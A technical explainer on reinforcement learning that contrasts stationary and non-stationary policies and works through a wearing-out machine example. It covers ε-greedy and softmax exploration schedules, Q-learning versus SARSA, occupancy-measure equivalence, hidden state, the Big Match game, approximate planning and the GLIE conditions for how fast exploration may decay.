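# Stationary and non-stationary policies: how exploration schedules affect what a learning agent optimises

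## Policies, stationarity and exploration rules

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves its choices by acting and observing the rewards that follow. The agent doesn't know at first which actions yield the most reward, so it has to try some that look poor on the evidence so far (exploration) as well as take those that look good (exploitation). Its exploration schedule sets how much it explores at each step, usually a lot early on and less later. The agent's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, therefore keeps changing while it learns. Much of the theory of sequential decisions concerns stationary policies, which never change. Only some of that theory applies to an agent that is still exploring, and identifying which parts do requires exact definitions.

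### A machine that wears out

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward r(s, a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier states or actions. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1.

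Suppose a machine is either sound or worn, and at each step the agent can run it or repair it. Running a sound machine earns 10 and leaves it sound or worn with equal probability. Running a worn machine earns 2 and leaves it worn. Repairing the machine earns nothing and makes it sound at the next step. We set γ to 0.5, which is lower than in most applications but keeps the arithmetic short.

The value function V^π(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards from state s when the agent follows policy π forever. The Q-function Q^π(s, a) is the same sum when the agent takes action a first and follows π afterwards:

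Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V^π(s′), summing over the next states s′.

Suppose π is "run when sound, repair when worn". Then V^π(sound) = 16 and V^π(worn) = 8, because 10 + 0.5 × (0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 8) = 16 and 0 + 0.5 × 16 = 8. Running the worn machine once before returning to π is worth 2 + 0.5 × 8 = 6, less than the 8 from repairing it. Repairing a sound machine once before returning to π is worth 0 + 0.5 × 16 = 8, less than the 16 from running it. In a discounted MDP, a policy is optimal if no single departure from it does better, so π is optimal.

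The discount factor γ can also be interpreted as the probability that the process survives each step, in which case the discounted value equals the expected undiscounted total reward before the process stops (Puterman and Chan, 2022, *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes*). Under either interpretation, distant steps count for very little. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the rewards after the first H steps add at most γ^H / (1 − γ) (lecture notes, University of Alberta). Even at γ = 0.99, the rewards after step 1,000 add no more than about 0.004. Exploration schedules often run much longer than 1,000 steps, so a discounted value measured from the first step barely depends on how the schedule ends.

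### Classes of policy

Puterman and Chan sort policies by the information they use and by whether they randomise. History-dependent policies are the widest class, in which the probability of an action may depend on every state and action so far. An example is "repair the machine once it has run worn three times in a row". Time-dependent policies, also called Markov policies, use only the current state and the step number, such as "repair a worn machine during the first 50 steps, and run it after that". A stationary stochastic policy uses only the current state, as in "repair a worn machine with probability 0.9, at every step". A stationary deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state.

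Each class contains the next, since a deterministic rule is a random rule that puts all its probability on one action, and a stationary policy is a time-dependent policy that uses the same rule at every step. Puterman and Chan also mention policies that use the history in the same way at every step, but set them aside as edge cases. Here, "stationary" means that the policy depends only on the current state.

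Policies in these classes need tables of very different sizes. A stationary deterministic policy for the machine needs two entries, one for each state. A time-dependent policy for ten steps needs twenty, one for each state at each step. A history-dependent policy needs an entry for every possible history, and at the tenth step alone there are 2^19 = 524,288 sequences of ten states and nine actions (counting those that the transition probabilities rule out). This table grows exponentially with the number of steps, and Puterman and Chan conclude that it is generally impossible to implement such policies over long horizons. Under several criteria, including discounted reward, some stationary deterministic policy does as well as any history-dependent policy.

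That result is about an agent that already knows the MDP or has someone to solve it. A learning agent is in the widest class almost by definition. Puterman and Chan leave past rewards out of the history because anyone with the reward function can work them out from the states and actions. A learner does not have the reward function, so the rewards give it new information. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, therefore define a "learning policy" as a non-stationary policy that maps all experience so far, including rewards, to a choice of action. Other authors call the policy that chooses actions during learning the behaviour policy. To keep this practical, the learner compresses its history into a short summary. In the rules that Singh and colleagues study, the summary consists of the current state s, the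 step number t, a table Q of estimated action values, and the number of earlier visits to the current state, n(s).

### Two exploration rules

The simplest way to turn a table of estimates into a policy that still explores is ε-greedy. With probability 1 − ε the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value, the greedy action, and with probability ε it draws one uniformly from all m actions. The draw can land on the greedy action too, so the probabilities are

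greedy action: 1 − ε + ε/m  
each other action: ε/m

With two actions and ε = 0.2, an agent that draws its random action from all actions takes the greedy action with probability 0.9. Some authors draw only from the non-greedy actions, which gives the greedy action probability 1 − ε, or 0.8 in this example, and each of the other m − 1 actions probability ε/(m − 1). The difference shrinks as the number of actions grows, but it is worth checking which rule a paper uses before comparing published settings. At ε = 1, drawing from all actions gives uniform random choice, whereas drawing from the non-greedy ones gives an agent that never takes the action it rates highest. From here on, ε is the probability of a random draw from all actions.

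Boltzmann exploration, or softmax, uses the sizes of the estimates as well as their order:

Pr(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/τ), summing over all actions b.

The temperature τ is positive. A high temperature makes the choice nearly uniform and a low one makes it nearly greedy. Singh and colleagues write the same rule with a coefficient β equal to 1/τ. If the agent has learned the correct values for the machine and uses τ = 2, it repairs with probability 0.73 in the worn state, where the values are 8 and 6. In the sound state, where they are 16 and 8, it runs the machine with probability 0.98. It therefore explores more when its estimates are close than when one action looks much better, while ε-greedy with ε = 0.2 chooses the worse action one time in ten in both states. However, the Boltzmann rule is sensitive to the units of reward. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same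 effect on a Boltzmann agent as dividing its temperature by ten, but does not change an ε-greedy agent's choices.

### Schedules

Each rule needs a value for its parameter at every step. The common schedules for ε are listed below, each with an example setting. The same shapes also work for temperature.

| Schedule | Formula | Setting | ε at step 100 | ε at step 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | ε₀ | ε₀ = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
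| Linear, with a floor | max(ε_min, ε₀ − kt) | from 1 to 0.1 over 10,000 steps | 0.991 | 0.1 |
| Exponential | ε₀ d^t | ε₀ = 1, d = 0.999 | 0.905 | 0.00005 |
| 1/t | c/t | c = 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Per-state count | c/n(s) | c = 0.5 | 0.05 after 10 visits to s | 0.0005 after 1,000 visits to s |

The ranking of the schedules by exploration rate changes over time. At step 100, the exponential schedule still randomises on nine steps out of ten, while the 1/t schedule randomises on one in a hundred. By step 10,000, the exponential rate has dropped below 1/t. Most of the theorems depend on long-run behaviour, so a plot of the first few thousand steps can be misleading.

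The per-state count addresses a weakness of schedules that lower ε according to total training time. Under such a schedule, an agent that first reaches a state late in training will hardly explore there, because ε is already close to zero. With ε = c/n(s), where n(s) is the number of visits to state s, the agent starts with plenty of exploration in each new state, however late it arrives. Singh and colleagues prove that this schedule is GLIE ("greedy in the limit with infinite exploration") for c between 0 and 1.

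Exploration can either decay, so that the policy comes ever closer to greedy, or persist. With decaying exploration, the agent can eventually settle on the best actions, but it adapts more slowly as exploration declines. An agent that explores persistently stays adaptable, but for as long as it runs it will sometimes deliberately choose actions it estimates to be worse.

### Q-learning and SARSA

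The estimates have to come from somewhere, and the two classic rules for updating them look almost the same. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in s′, the agent revises one entry of its table:

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) ]  
SARSA: Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) ]

Here α is the step size, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far new evidence moves the old estimate. The two rules differ only in the next action they use. Q-learning uses the action with the highest estimate in s′, whether or not the agent takes it, while SARSA uses a′, the action the agent actually takes there. SARSA is named after the sequence its update uses: state, action, reward, state, action.

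Suppose that, for the machine, Q(worn, repair) is 4, Q(sound, run) is 12, Q(sound, repair) is 5, and α is 0.1. The agent repairs the worn machine, earns nothing, finds it sound, and then explores by repairing it again. Q-learning computes 0 + 0.5 × 12 = 6 and raises its estimate from 4 to 4.2. SARSA computes 0 + 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 and lowers the same estimate to 3.85. If the agent had run the sound machine instead, both rules would have given 4.2. Singh and colleagues note that the two updates are identical if the agent never explores.

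SARSA is an on-policy method. It estimates the value of the behaviour policy, including its exploratory mistakes, so exploration directly affects its estimates. Q-learning is off-policy because its target policy (the one whose value it estimates) is the greedy one, whatever the agent does. Not everyone uses these terms this way. In *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies*, Nanda and Chen (2025) use "Q-learning with on-policy sampling" when the behaviour policy follows the current estimates, and reserve "off-policy" for a stationary behaviour policy. Their phrase describes how the data are collected, and the update is still the Q-learning update above, with its maximum over next actions.

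### When an ε-greedy agent is stationary

People often describe an agent with constant ε as following a fixed policy. Whether it does depends on the table of estimates.

If ε is constant and the table no longer changes, the policy is stationary. In the machine example, an agent with ε = 0.2 and the correct values repairs a worn machine with probability 0.9 at any step. This describes a trained agent whose designers have switched learning off but left some randomness in.

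If ε is constant and the agent is still learning, the policy is not stationary. As Singh and colleagues describe it, the probability of taking the top-ranked action stays the same, but which action ranks highest changes with the estimates. Suppose that early in training the agent's estimates for the worn state are 6.1 for running the machine and 6.0 for repairing it. The agent runs the worn machine with probability 0.9. If one small update swaps the order, that probability drops to 0.1, even though ε has not changed.

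A Boltzmann agent's policy also changes with its estimates, but gradually. At τ = 2, the same swap lowers the probability of running the worn machine from about 0.51 to about 0.49. Nanda and Chen rely on this smoothness. They study a policy that mixes a uniform draw (weight ε) with a softmax (weight 1 − ε), and they exclude τ = 0, where it would become ε-greedy. They class the policy as time-varying even when ε and τ are constant, because the estimates vary. They observe that Q-learning in practice almost always uses a time-varying policy, although most finite-time analyses assume a stationary behaviour policy.

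If ε falls over time, the policy is non-stationary even if the estimates are perfect and never change. An agent that repairs a worn machine with probability 0.9 when ε is 0.2 does so with probability 0.99 when ε reaches 0.02. This case is milder than a changing table, because the ranking of the actions stays the same and someone who knows the schedule can predict every future probability. If ε depends only on the time step, the policy depends on time but not on history. If ε depends on a count of visits to each state, the policy also depends on history, because the counts depend on where the agent has been. A typical learner has both a falling ε and a changing table.

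### Putting the clock into the state

There is a standard way to make any of these rules formally stationary, which is to redefine the state. Given a time-dependent rule π_t(a | s), let the new state be the pair (s, t). Action a then leads from (s, t) to (s′, t + 1) with the old probability P(s′ | s, a), the rewards stay as they were, and the policy

π(a | (s, t)) = π_t(a | s)

depends on nothing but the new state. It is stationary by definition, and it behaves exactly as before.

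With a per-state schedule, an agent choosing an action in s looks up only the visit count n(s). But the new state must carry the counts for all states, because it has to determine the probabilities of its own successor, which includes the count for whichever state comes next. If the agent is still learning, the new state must also carry the table of estimates, and the update rule becomes part of the transition probabilities. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, starts from a formulation of this kind, in which the agent has an internal state, a policy that maps the internal state to an action, and a function that updates the internal state after each observation. If the internal state includes the table, the clock and the counts, the map from internal state to action can stay fixed.

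This is legitimate, and sometimes useful in proofs, but it has considerable drawbacks. One is that the number of states grows quickly. The machine has two states, and adding a clock that runs for 10,000 steps makes 20,000. Adding visit counts is far worse, since there are about 4.3 trillion ways to divide 100 visits among ten states. The Alberta notes call the general problem the curse of dimensionality, Richard Bellman's term. A state made of d components, each with two possible values, has 2^d configurations. A table of estimates has one real-valued component for every state-action pair.

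The other drawback of including the clock in the state matters more for learning. Singh and colleagues assume that every state is reachable from every other, because an agent normally has to revisit states many times to learn their values. Time only moves forward, so an agent whose state includes the clock sees each state at most once and cannot average over repeated visits. Problems that restart are a partial exception. If the machine begins afresh every 20 steps and the clock restarts with it, the agent meets "worn, at step 7" many times. However, exploration schedules normally count the steps of the whole training run, and that count does not restart. The policy is stationary in the larger state space, but theorems that require repeated visits do not apply there.

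### Other things called stationary

An environment is stationary when its transition probabilities and rewards do not change with time. Puterman and Chan use the word in this sense for transition probabilities, a few pages before they apply it to policies. The machine is a stationary environment however the agent behaves. If a sound machine earned 10 per run at first and 5 after a thousand steps, the environment would be non-stationary even if the agent never changed its policy. The drop in earnings would also be a reason to keep ε above zero, since an agent that has stopped exploring may never find out that repairs have become less worthwhile. Confusion arises because SARSA estimates the value of the agent's own policy, and that value changes whenever the policy changes, so a SARSA learner has a moving target even in a stationary environment.

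A stationary distribution gives the long-run share of time that a fixed policy spends in each state, where these shares exist. Under ε-greedy with ε = 0.2 and the correct ranking of actions, the machine is sound two thirds of the time and worn one third. If the ranking in the worn state is reversed, the agent mostly runs a worn machine, and the worn share rises to 9/11, or 82 per cent. One small update to the table can therefore change which states the agent mostly sees, and so the data for all its later updates. While the policy keeps changing, each version has its own stationary distribution, and the agent may not follow any version long enough to reach it. If the state includes the clock, no stationary distribution exists, because the process never returns to a state it has left.

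In optimisation, a stationary point is a setting of an agent's parameters at which the gradient of some objective (the vector of its slopes) is zero. It can be a maximum, a minimum or a saddle. The term need not involve time. An agent that always picks actions uniformly at random has a stationary policy, but its parameters may be nowhere near a stationary point of expected reward. An agent whose parameters have settled at a stationary point still follows a non-stationary policy while its ε is falling.

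## When a stationary policy is enough

Every finite MDP with discounted reward has an optimal policy that is both stationary and deterministic. From every starting state, it does at least as well as any policy that randomises or whose actions depend on the time step or the full history. An agent that knows the transition probabilities and rewards can therefore search only the stationary deterministic policies, of which there are finitely many (four for the machine). The theorem covers planning in a known MDP but doesn't cover learning.

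### Why the theorem holds

The proof uses the Bellman operator T, which turns one table v of state values into another:

(Tv)(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ]

The new entry for s is the highest return the agent can expect if it acts once and then receives v(s′), where s′ is the state it reaches.

If two tables differ by at most D in every state, then for any given action the two bracketed quantities differ by at most γD, because averaging over next states cannot increase the difference and the discount factor shrinks it. The maxima over actions therefore also differ by at most γD, which makes T a contraction. Applying T repeatedly brings every starting table towards the same limit v\*, the only table that T leaves unchanged.

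For the machine, with γ = 0.5 and a starting table of zeros, the first few rounds are as follows.

| Applications of T | Sound | Worn | Largest error | Better action when worn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 | – |
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 6 | run |
| 2 | 13 | 5 | 3 | repair |
| 3 | 14.5 | 6.5 | 1.5 | repair |
| 4 | 15.25 | 7.25 | 0.75 | repair |
| limit | 16 | 8 | 0 | repair |

The largest error at least halves in each round. The limit, 16 and 8, is the value of "run when sound, repair when worn".

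Let π be a policy that is greedy on v\*, meaning that in each state it picks an action that attains the maximum. Using π's action in place of the maximum also leaves v\* unchanged. Only π's own value function has that property, so it must equal v\*. Scherrer and Lesner (2012), in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, state that a policy is optimal if and only if it is greedy on v\*.

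No policy, even one that uses the history, can have an expected return above v\*(s) from state s. Since v\*(s) is a maximum over actions, no action in s can give an expected reward plus discounted v\*(s′) above v\*(s). An agent that follows any policy for n steps, and then receives the v\* of the state it is in, therefore expects at most v\*(s) in total. That final v\* is discounted by γ^n, which goes to zero as n grows, so the expected return from following the policy indefinitely is also at most v\*(s).

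A stationary policy is enough in a discounted MDP because the agent faces the same problem each time it enters a given state. Its past doesn't change what it can earn from there, and there is no deadline. If repairing a worn machine is best at step 3, it is also best at step 3,000.

However, computing T requires P and r, which a learner does not have. A learner that happened to follow "run when sound, repair when worn" from its first step would act optimally. But it would have no evidence that its policy was good, because it would never see what happens when it repairs a sound machine or runs a worn one.

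### Replacing a changing policy with a fixed one

For any policy, optimal or not, and any fixed starting state, some stationary stochastic policy has the same expected discounted reward. This holds even for a learner whose ε falls and whose table of estimates changes.

The proof uses the discounted frequency of each state-action pair, also called the occupancy measure:

d(s, a) = Σ γ^t Pr(s_t = s and a_t = a), summing over t = 0, 1, 2, ...

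The expected discounted reward is the sum of d(s, a) r(s, a) over all state-action pairs, so two policies with the same frequencies d(s, a) have the same value. Lecture notes from UCSB use this fact to show that planners need only consider stationary policies.

We can find the matching policy by removing the dependence on history first and then the dependence on time. *A Note on Memoryless Rules for Controlling Sequential Control Processes* (Derman and Strauch, 1966) shows how to remove the dependence on history. For any rule, take the probability that it chooses action a at step t, given only the state at step t. A new rule that uses these probabilities depends only on the current state and the time step. Derman and Strauch proved by induction that, at every step, each state-action pair has the same probability under both rules.

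Removing time requires discounting. The stationary policy is

σ(a | s) = d(s, a) / Σ d(s, b), summing over all actions b,

with any choice at all in states that the original policy never reaches. To see why it works, write d(s) for the discounted frequency of state s and μ(s) for the probability of starting there. Under any policy,

d(s′) = μ(s′) + γ Σ d(s, a) P(s′ | s, a), summing over all s and a.

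Since d(s, a) = d(s) σ(a | s), this is a set of linear equations in the state frequencies, and it has only one solution because γ is below 1. The frequencies under σ satisfy the same equations, so the two sets of frequencies are equal. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) credits the proof to Borkar (1988). *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) restates a version from Puterman's textbook that goes from policies to frequencies and back. *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (2018) gives the same formula for σ in undiscounted problems that end after a limited expected number of steps.

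A problem with one state shows how much the equivalence hides. The good action earns 1, the bad action earns 0, and γ is 0.9. An agent with decaying exploration takes the bad action with probability 0.5^(t+1) at step t, so half the time at step 0, a quarter of the time at step 1, and so on. The discounted frequency of the bad action is

Σ 0.9^t × 0.5^(t+1) = 0.5 / (1 − 0.45) = 10/11.

The discounted frequencies of the two actions sum to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the bad action's share is 1/11. A stationary policy that takes the bad action with probability 1/11 at every step has the same value, 100/11 or about 9.09.

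Yet the two agents behave very differently. On average, the decaying agent takes the bad action once in its entire life, while the stationary one takes it 100 times in the first 1,100 steps. Their discounted returns are equal because the decaying agent's mistakes come early, when rewards are weighted most heavily.

The match also depends on when the measurement starts. From step 10 onwards, each of the decaying agent's probabilities of a bad action is 1/1,024 of what it was ten steps earlier, so the equivalent share is 1/11 divided by 1,024, or about 0.00009. The agent's remaining value is 9.9991, while the policy that matched it at step 0 is still worth 9.09. A decaying schedule therefore has a different stationary equivalent at every step.

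Another limit is that the stationary policy matches only expected frequencies. Suppose an agent flips a coin once at the start and, depending on the result, takes either the good action or the bad action forever. It earns 10 or 0, with an expected value of 5. The matching stationary policy flips a new coin at every step. It has the same expected value, but it almost never earns close to 10 or 0. The two policies are therefore not equivalent for someone who cares about the risk of a very poor outcome.

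Without discounting, a matching stationary policy may not exist. Derman and Strauch cite examples of long-run average frequencies that no stationary policy achieves. Such cases matter most when the agent has to satisfy a constraint. Suppose an agent must spend half its time at each of two sites and move between them as rarely as possible. If it never moves, it breaks the constraint. If it moves with a fixed positive probability p at every step, it meets the constraint but moves on a fraction p of all steps. An agent that alternates between the sites, staying for one step, then two, then three, and so on, also meets the constraint in the long run, and its fraction of moves falls to zero. A stationary policy that meets the constraint can make this fraction arbitrarily small, but not zero. This problem does not arise if every stationary deterministic policy leads to a single recurring set of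 states. It arises here because an agent that never moves could stay at either site.

### Deadlines

If the problem ends at a known step, the time remaining affects what the agent should do. On the last step, repairing a worn machine earns nothing and running it earns 2, so the agent should run it. With two or more steps left, the agent should repair it. The machine's table of values shows the same switch, from running after one application of T to repairing after two or more.

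Over three undiscounted steps starting from a sound machine, the best policy repairs a worn machine at the second step but runs it at the third, for an expected total of 23. The best stationary policy always repairs a worn machine, and its expected total is only 22.5 because repairs at the last step are pointless. The lecture slides *Theory and Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (He and Cevher, 2023) note that finite-horizon objectives call for a time-dependent policy, though still a deterministic one.

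If we interpret γ as the probability of surviving each step, a discounted problem also ends, but at an unpredictable time. The agent's expected remaining lifetime is the same however long it has been running, so it never has a known last step to plan for.

### Hidden state

The optimality theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state. In a partially observable MDP, the agent sees only an observation, and different states can produce the same one. A stationary policy that depends only on the current observation may then do very badly. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) gives an example with two hidden states that look identical and two actions, A and B. In one state, B earns a reward and moves the agent to the other state, while A incurs a penalty of the same size and leaves the agent where it is.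 In the other state, the effects of A and B are reversed.

The values below are for a reward of 1, a cost of 1, γ = 0.9 and an equal chance of starting in either state.

| Policy | Expected discounted reward |
|---|---|
| Always A, or always B | −9 |
| A or B with equal probability at each step | 0 |
| Alternate A and B | 9 |
| Best policy for an agent that sees the state | 10 |

An agent that always takes A soon gets stuck in the state where A is wrong. Randomising gets it out, and no stationary policy does better. An agent that alternates makes at most one mistake, at the first step, and only needs to remember whether the step number is odd or even. Increasing the reward and the penalty together makes these differences in performance as large as we like.

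In the example, two conclusions of the theorem fail separately, since the best stationary policy is no longer deterministic and the best policy of any kind is no longer stationary. Singh and colleagues also constructed a problem in which no stationary policy is best for every observation, because making one action more likely raises the value of one observation and lowers the value of another. *Learning Policies with External Memory* cites a proof by Littman that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient general method.

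In an ordinary MDP, what Q-learning eventually learns does not depend on how the agent explores, as long as it keeps trying every action in every state. But when state is hidden and several states share an observation, the agent's choices affect which of those states it is usually in when it sees that observation. Singh and colleagues found that Q-learning's limit then depends on the exploration policy, and they had to assume a fixed policy to prove convergence.

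### An opponent who can adapt

In the Big Match, which Gillette introduced in 1957, Player 1 sees the full state but still needs memory. At each stage, Player 1 hides one or two pebbles and Player 2 guesses how many. Player 1 wins a point if the guess is wrong and loses a point if it is right. Once Player 1 hides one pebble, the choices end and that stage's result repeats at every later stage.

Player 2 can hold the average at zero by guessing at random. Whether Player 1 can do the same depends on what it knows about the length of the game. *The Big Match with a clock and a bit of memory* gives the solution when the number of stages is known: Player 1 hides one pebble with probability 1/(k + 1) when k stages remain. With two stages left, that probability is 1/3. If Player 2 guesses "one", Player 1 loses two points with probability 1/3, and otherwise wins one point and plays a final stage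 with an expected value of zero, so the expected total is −2/3 + 2/3 = 0. A guess of "two" reverses the signs and also gives zero. This strategy depends on the clock but not on past guesses.

With discounted payoffs, a stationary strategy is enough. Hiding one pebble with probability (1 − γ)/(2 − γ) at every stage makes both guesses worth exactly zero. At γ = 0.99, this probability is 1/101.

If Player 1 instead wants a good average over any sufficiently long game, without knowing its length, neither a fixed probability nor a clock helps. A strategy that ignores past guesses fixes in advance the probability that Player 1 first hides a single pebble at each stage. Player 2 can guess "one" until almost all of that probability has passed, and "two" from then on. If Player 1 hides a single pebble early, Player 2 guesses correctly and Player 1 loses forever. Otherwise, Player 1 wins the early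 stages but loses nearly every later one, and in a long enough game the early wins hardly affect the average. Player 1 therefore cannot guarantee an average much above −1, the worst possible.

Blackwell and Ferguson solved this problem in 1968 with strategies that depend on past guesses. One of them uses only the number of times Player 2 has guessed "one" minus the number of times it has guessed "two", and guarantees an average as close to zero as Player 1 likes in every sufficiently long game. Past guesses matter, even though they do not affect the payoffs still available, because a fixed plan leaves Player 1 open to exploitation and it has to protect itself against every possible opponent, including one whose guesses follow a pattern over time.

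Later work narrowed down how much memory Player 1 needs. *The Big Match with a clock and a bit of memory* proves that two memory states are enough if the strategy also uses a clock and updates its memory at random. No finite memory is enough if Player 1 has no clock or updates the memory deterministically. For all stochastic games, *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (2025) shows that a number of memory states proportional to log n is enough for the first n stages. If the memory is public, no bounded number of states is enough for the Big Match.

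### Planning with errors

Non-stationary policies can also be useful in an ordinary discounted MDP, where an optimal stationary policy certainly exists. The difficulty is in computing it. In large problems, each application of T is only approximate. Suppose every application is wrong by up to δ in any state, and the planner then acts greedily on the latest table. After many rounds, the guarantee is that this stationary policy falls short of optimal by at most

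2γδ / (1 − γ)².

Scherrer and Lesner showed that this bound cannot be improved, since there is a problem that attains it in the limit. They then proposed keeping the greedy policies from the last m rounds and cycling through them, with the newest first. Nothing else about the computation changes, but the bound falls to

2γδ / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ^m)).

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no policy can earn more than 100. If δ is 0.001, the loss is guaranteed to be at most 19.8 for the stationary policy, about 0.31 for a cycle of 100 policies, and close to 0.2 for very long cycles. Cycles need more memory to store the extra policies.

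Their worst-case problem shows where the gain comes from. The states form a line. In each state except the last, the agent can move along the line without penalty or stay where it is and incur one, so it should always move. The errors make staying look exactly as good as moving in one state, a different one in each round of planning. If the planner breaks the tie by staying, the stationary policy from that round stays in that state forever and incurs the penalty at every step. A policy that cycles takes its next action from the previous round's policy, which moves on from there, so it incurs the penalty only once.

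These are worst-case guarantees, so a stationary policy computed with errors may still perform well. They are also consistent with the optimality theorem, which guarantees that an optimal stationary policy exists but not that an imperfect planner can get close to it.

### When the agent does not know the MDP

An agent that doesn't know which MDP it is in has a hidden-state problem of a special kind, in which the hidden part never changes. It can deal with this by keeping a belief b, a probability for each MDP M that it considers possible. After taking action a in state s and arriving in s′, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

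new b(M) is proportional to b(M) × P_M(s′ | s, a),

with a further factor for the likelihood of the reward if the rewards are also unknown.

The agent's problem can be rewritten with the pair (s, b) as the state, where s is the state of the MDP and b is the agent's belief about which MDP it is in. The agent predicts the next state and reward by averaging over the MDPs in its belief, and Bayes' rule gives the next belief. The dynamics and rewards of this larger problem are therefore known, including how the belief will change with each observation. There are infinitely many possible beliefs, but the contraction argument still applies if the number of actions is finite and the rewards are bounded. Some stationary deterministic policy in (s, b) is therefore optimal, and an agent that follows it is Bayes-optimal. The same policy is non-stationary in s alone, because the belief changes with experience.

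Suppose there is only one state, γ is 0.9, and the agent can choose between a familiar action that always earns 0.6 and a new one that earns either 1 every time or 0 every time. The agent considers these two possibilities equally likely. The new action has an expected reward of only 0.5, but trying it once shows which possibility is true. If it earns 1, the agent keeps taking it, for a discounted total of 10. If it earns 0, the agent goes back to the familiar action, for a discounted total of 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. Trying the new action therefore earns 7.7 on average, compared with 6 from always taking the familiar one.

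A stationary policy that depends only on the state must choose the new action with the same probability forever, whatever the agent has seen. The best such policy never tries the new action, and its expected return is 6. Being able to change its behaviour after one observation raises the agent's expected return by 1.7, to 7.7. This is 0.3 less than the 8 it would expect if it knew the truth from the start.

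The Bayes-optimal rule in this example is to take the new action whenever the probability that it is the good one exceeds 3/23, or about 0.13. The agent needs no ε or schedule, because it explores when the expected value of the information exceeds the reward it expects to give up. It may stop exploring without finding the best action, as it does here if its initial belief is below the threshold.

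Using beliefs has the same drawback as putting the clock into the state. Suppose the agent knows everything about the machine except the probability that a run wears it out, and initially considers all values equally likely. Its belief then depends on how many runs have worn the machine out and how many have not. After three runs that did and seven that did not, it predicts wear with probability (3 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 1/3. Every run adds to one of these counts, so no two runs start from the same belief, and the agent has to plan through all the beliefs it might reach. This quickly becomes impractical when many probabilities are unknown. The result also depends on the prior, since an agent that initially gives the true MDP zero probability can never come to believe in it.

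## How fast exploration may fade

An agent whose exploration fades too quickly may stop exploring before it has found the best actions. A learning policy is GLIE ("greedy in the limit with infinite exploration"), as Singh and colleagues define it, if it meets two conditions:

- in every state that the agent visits infinitely often, it takes every action infinitely often;
- the probability that it takes a non-greedy action falls to zero.

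SARSA converges to an optimal policy only if the agent explores forever and its policy becomes greedy in the limit. The agent can meet both conditions by exploring at longer and longer intervals. Constant ε and a linear schedule with a floor above zero meet only the first. An agent that is greedy from the start may never try some actions.

Murphy gives ε-greedy with ε "vanishing to 0 gradually" as an example of GLIE. This leaves open how slowly ε must decline, and some schedules that look gradual are too fast.

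### When an agent keeps trying an action

Suppose an agent keeps returning to the same state and underrates one action there. Let p_k be the probability that it takes this action on visit k, counting from k = 0. If the choices are independent, the probability that it never takes the action is the product of 1 − p_k over all visits.

With p_k = 1/(k+2)², the probabilities are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, and the product is

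3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × ...

The product of the first n factors is (n + 2)/(2(n + 1)), which approaches 1/2 as n grows. The probability that the agent never takes the action is therefore 1/2, even though it has a positive chance of taking it on every visit.

With p_k = 1/(k+2), the product is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × ..., and the first n factors multiply to 1/(n + 1). This goes to zero as n grows, so the agent is certain to take the action eventually, although after 99 visits there is still a 1 per cent chance that it hasn't.

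The squared example comes from *Convergence of Monte Carlo Optimistic Policy Iteration* (Oliviers and Vinnicombe, 2026), where it concerns the state-action pairs that start training episodes. A common assumption is that every pair has a positive probability of starting each episode. This allows the probabilities to shrink too fast, so Oliviers and Vinnicombe require a fixed positive minimum instead.

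The two examples differ in the sum of the probabilities, which is the expected number of times the agent takes the action. This sum is about 0.64 for 1/(k+2)² and infinite for 1/(k+2). The Borel–Cantelli lemma gives the general rule. If the sum is finite, the agent takes the action only finitely often, because otherwise the expected number of times would be infinite. If the sum is infinite and the choices are independent, the agent takes the action infinitely often. The probability that it never takes the action from a given visit onwards is at most exp(−sum of the remaining probabilities), which is zero because the remaining sum is still infinite.

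A learner's choices are not independent, because what it does on one visit changes its estimates and therefore its probabilities on the next. Suppose an agent flips a coin once to decide whether to take an action on every visit or on none. Before the flip, the probability of the action is 1/2 for every visit, and these probabilities sum to infinity, but half the time the agent never takes the action. Singh and colleagues therefore use an extended version of the lemma, which adds up the probabilities given everything that has happened so far. After the flip these are all 1 or all 0, so their sum is infinite if the agent always takes the action and finite if it never does.

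For a schedule of the form k^(−α), the sum is infinite if α is at most 1 and finite if α is larger. Exponential decay always has a finite sum. With ε = 0.999^t, the agent makes about 1,000 random draws in total. That is plenty for the two-state machine, but in a problem with 1,000 states and two actions it averages only half a draw per state-action pair.

### Counting visits to each state

The per-state schedule ε = c/n(s) meets both conditions if c is between 0 and 1 and n(s) includes the current visit. On the i-th visit to s, the agent chooses at random with probability c/i, and each of the m actions is equally likely to be chosen. It therefore takes each action with probability at least c/(mi). These lower bounds have an infinite sum because the sum of 1/i is infinite, so if the agent visits s infinitely often, it takes every action there infinitely often. n(s) also grows without limit,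 so ε falls to zero.

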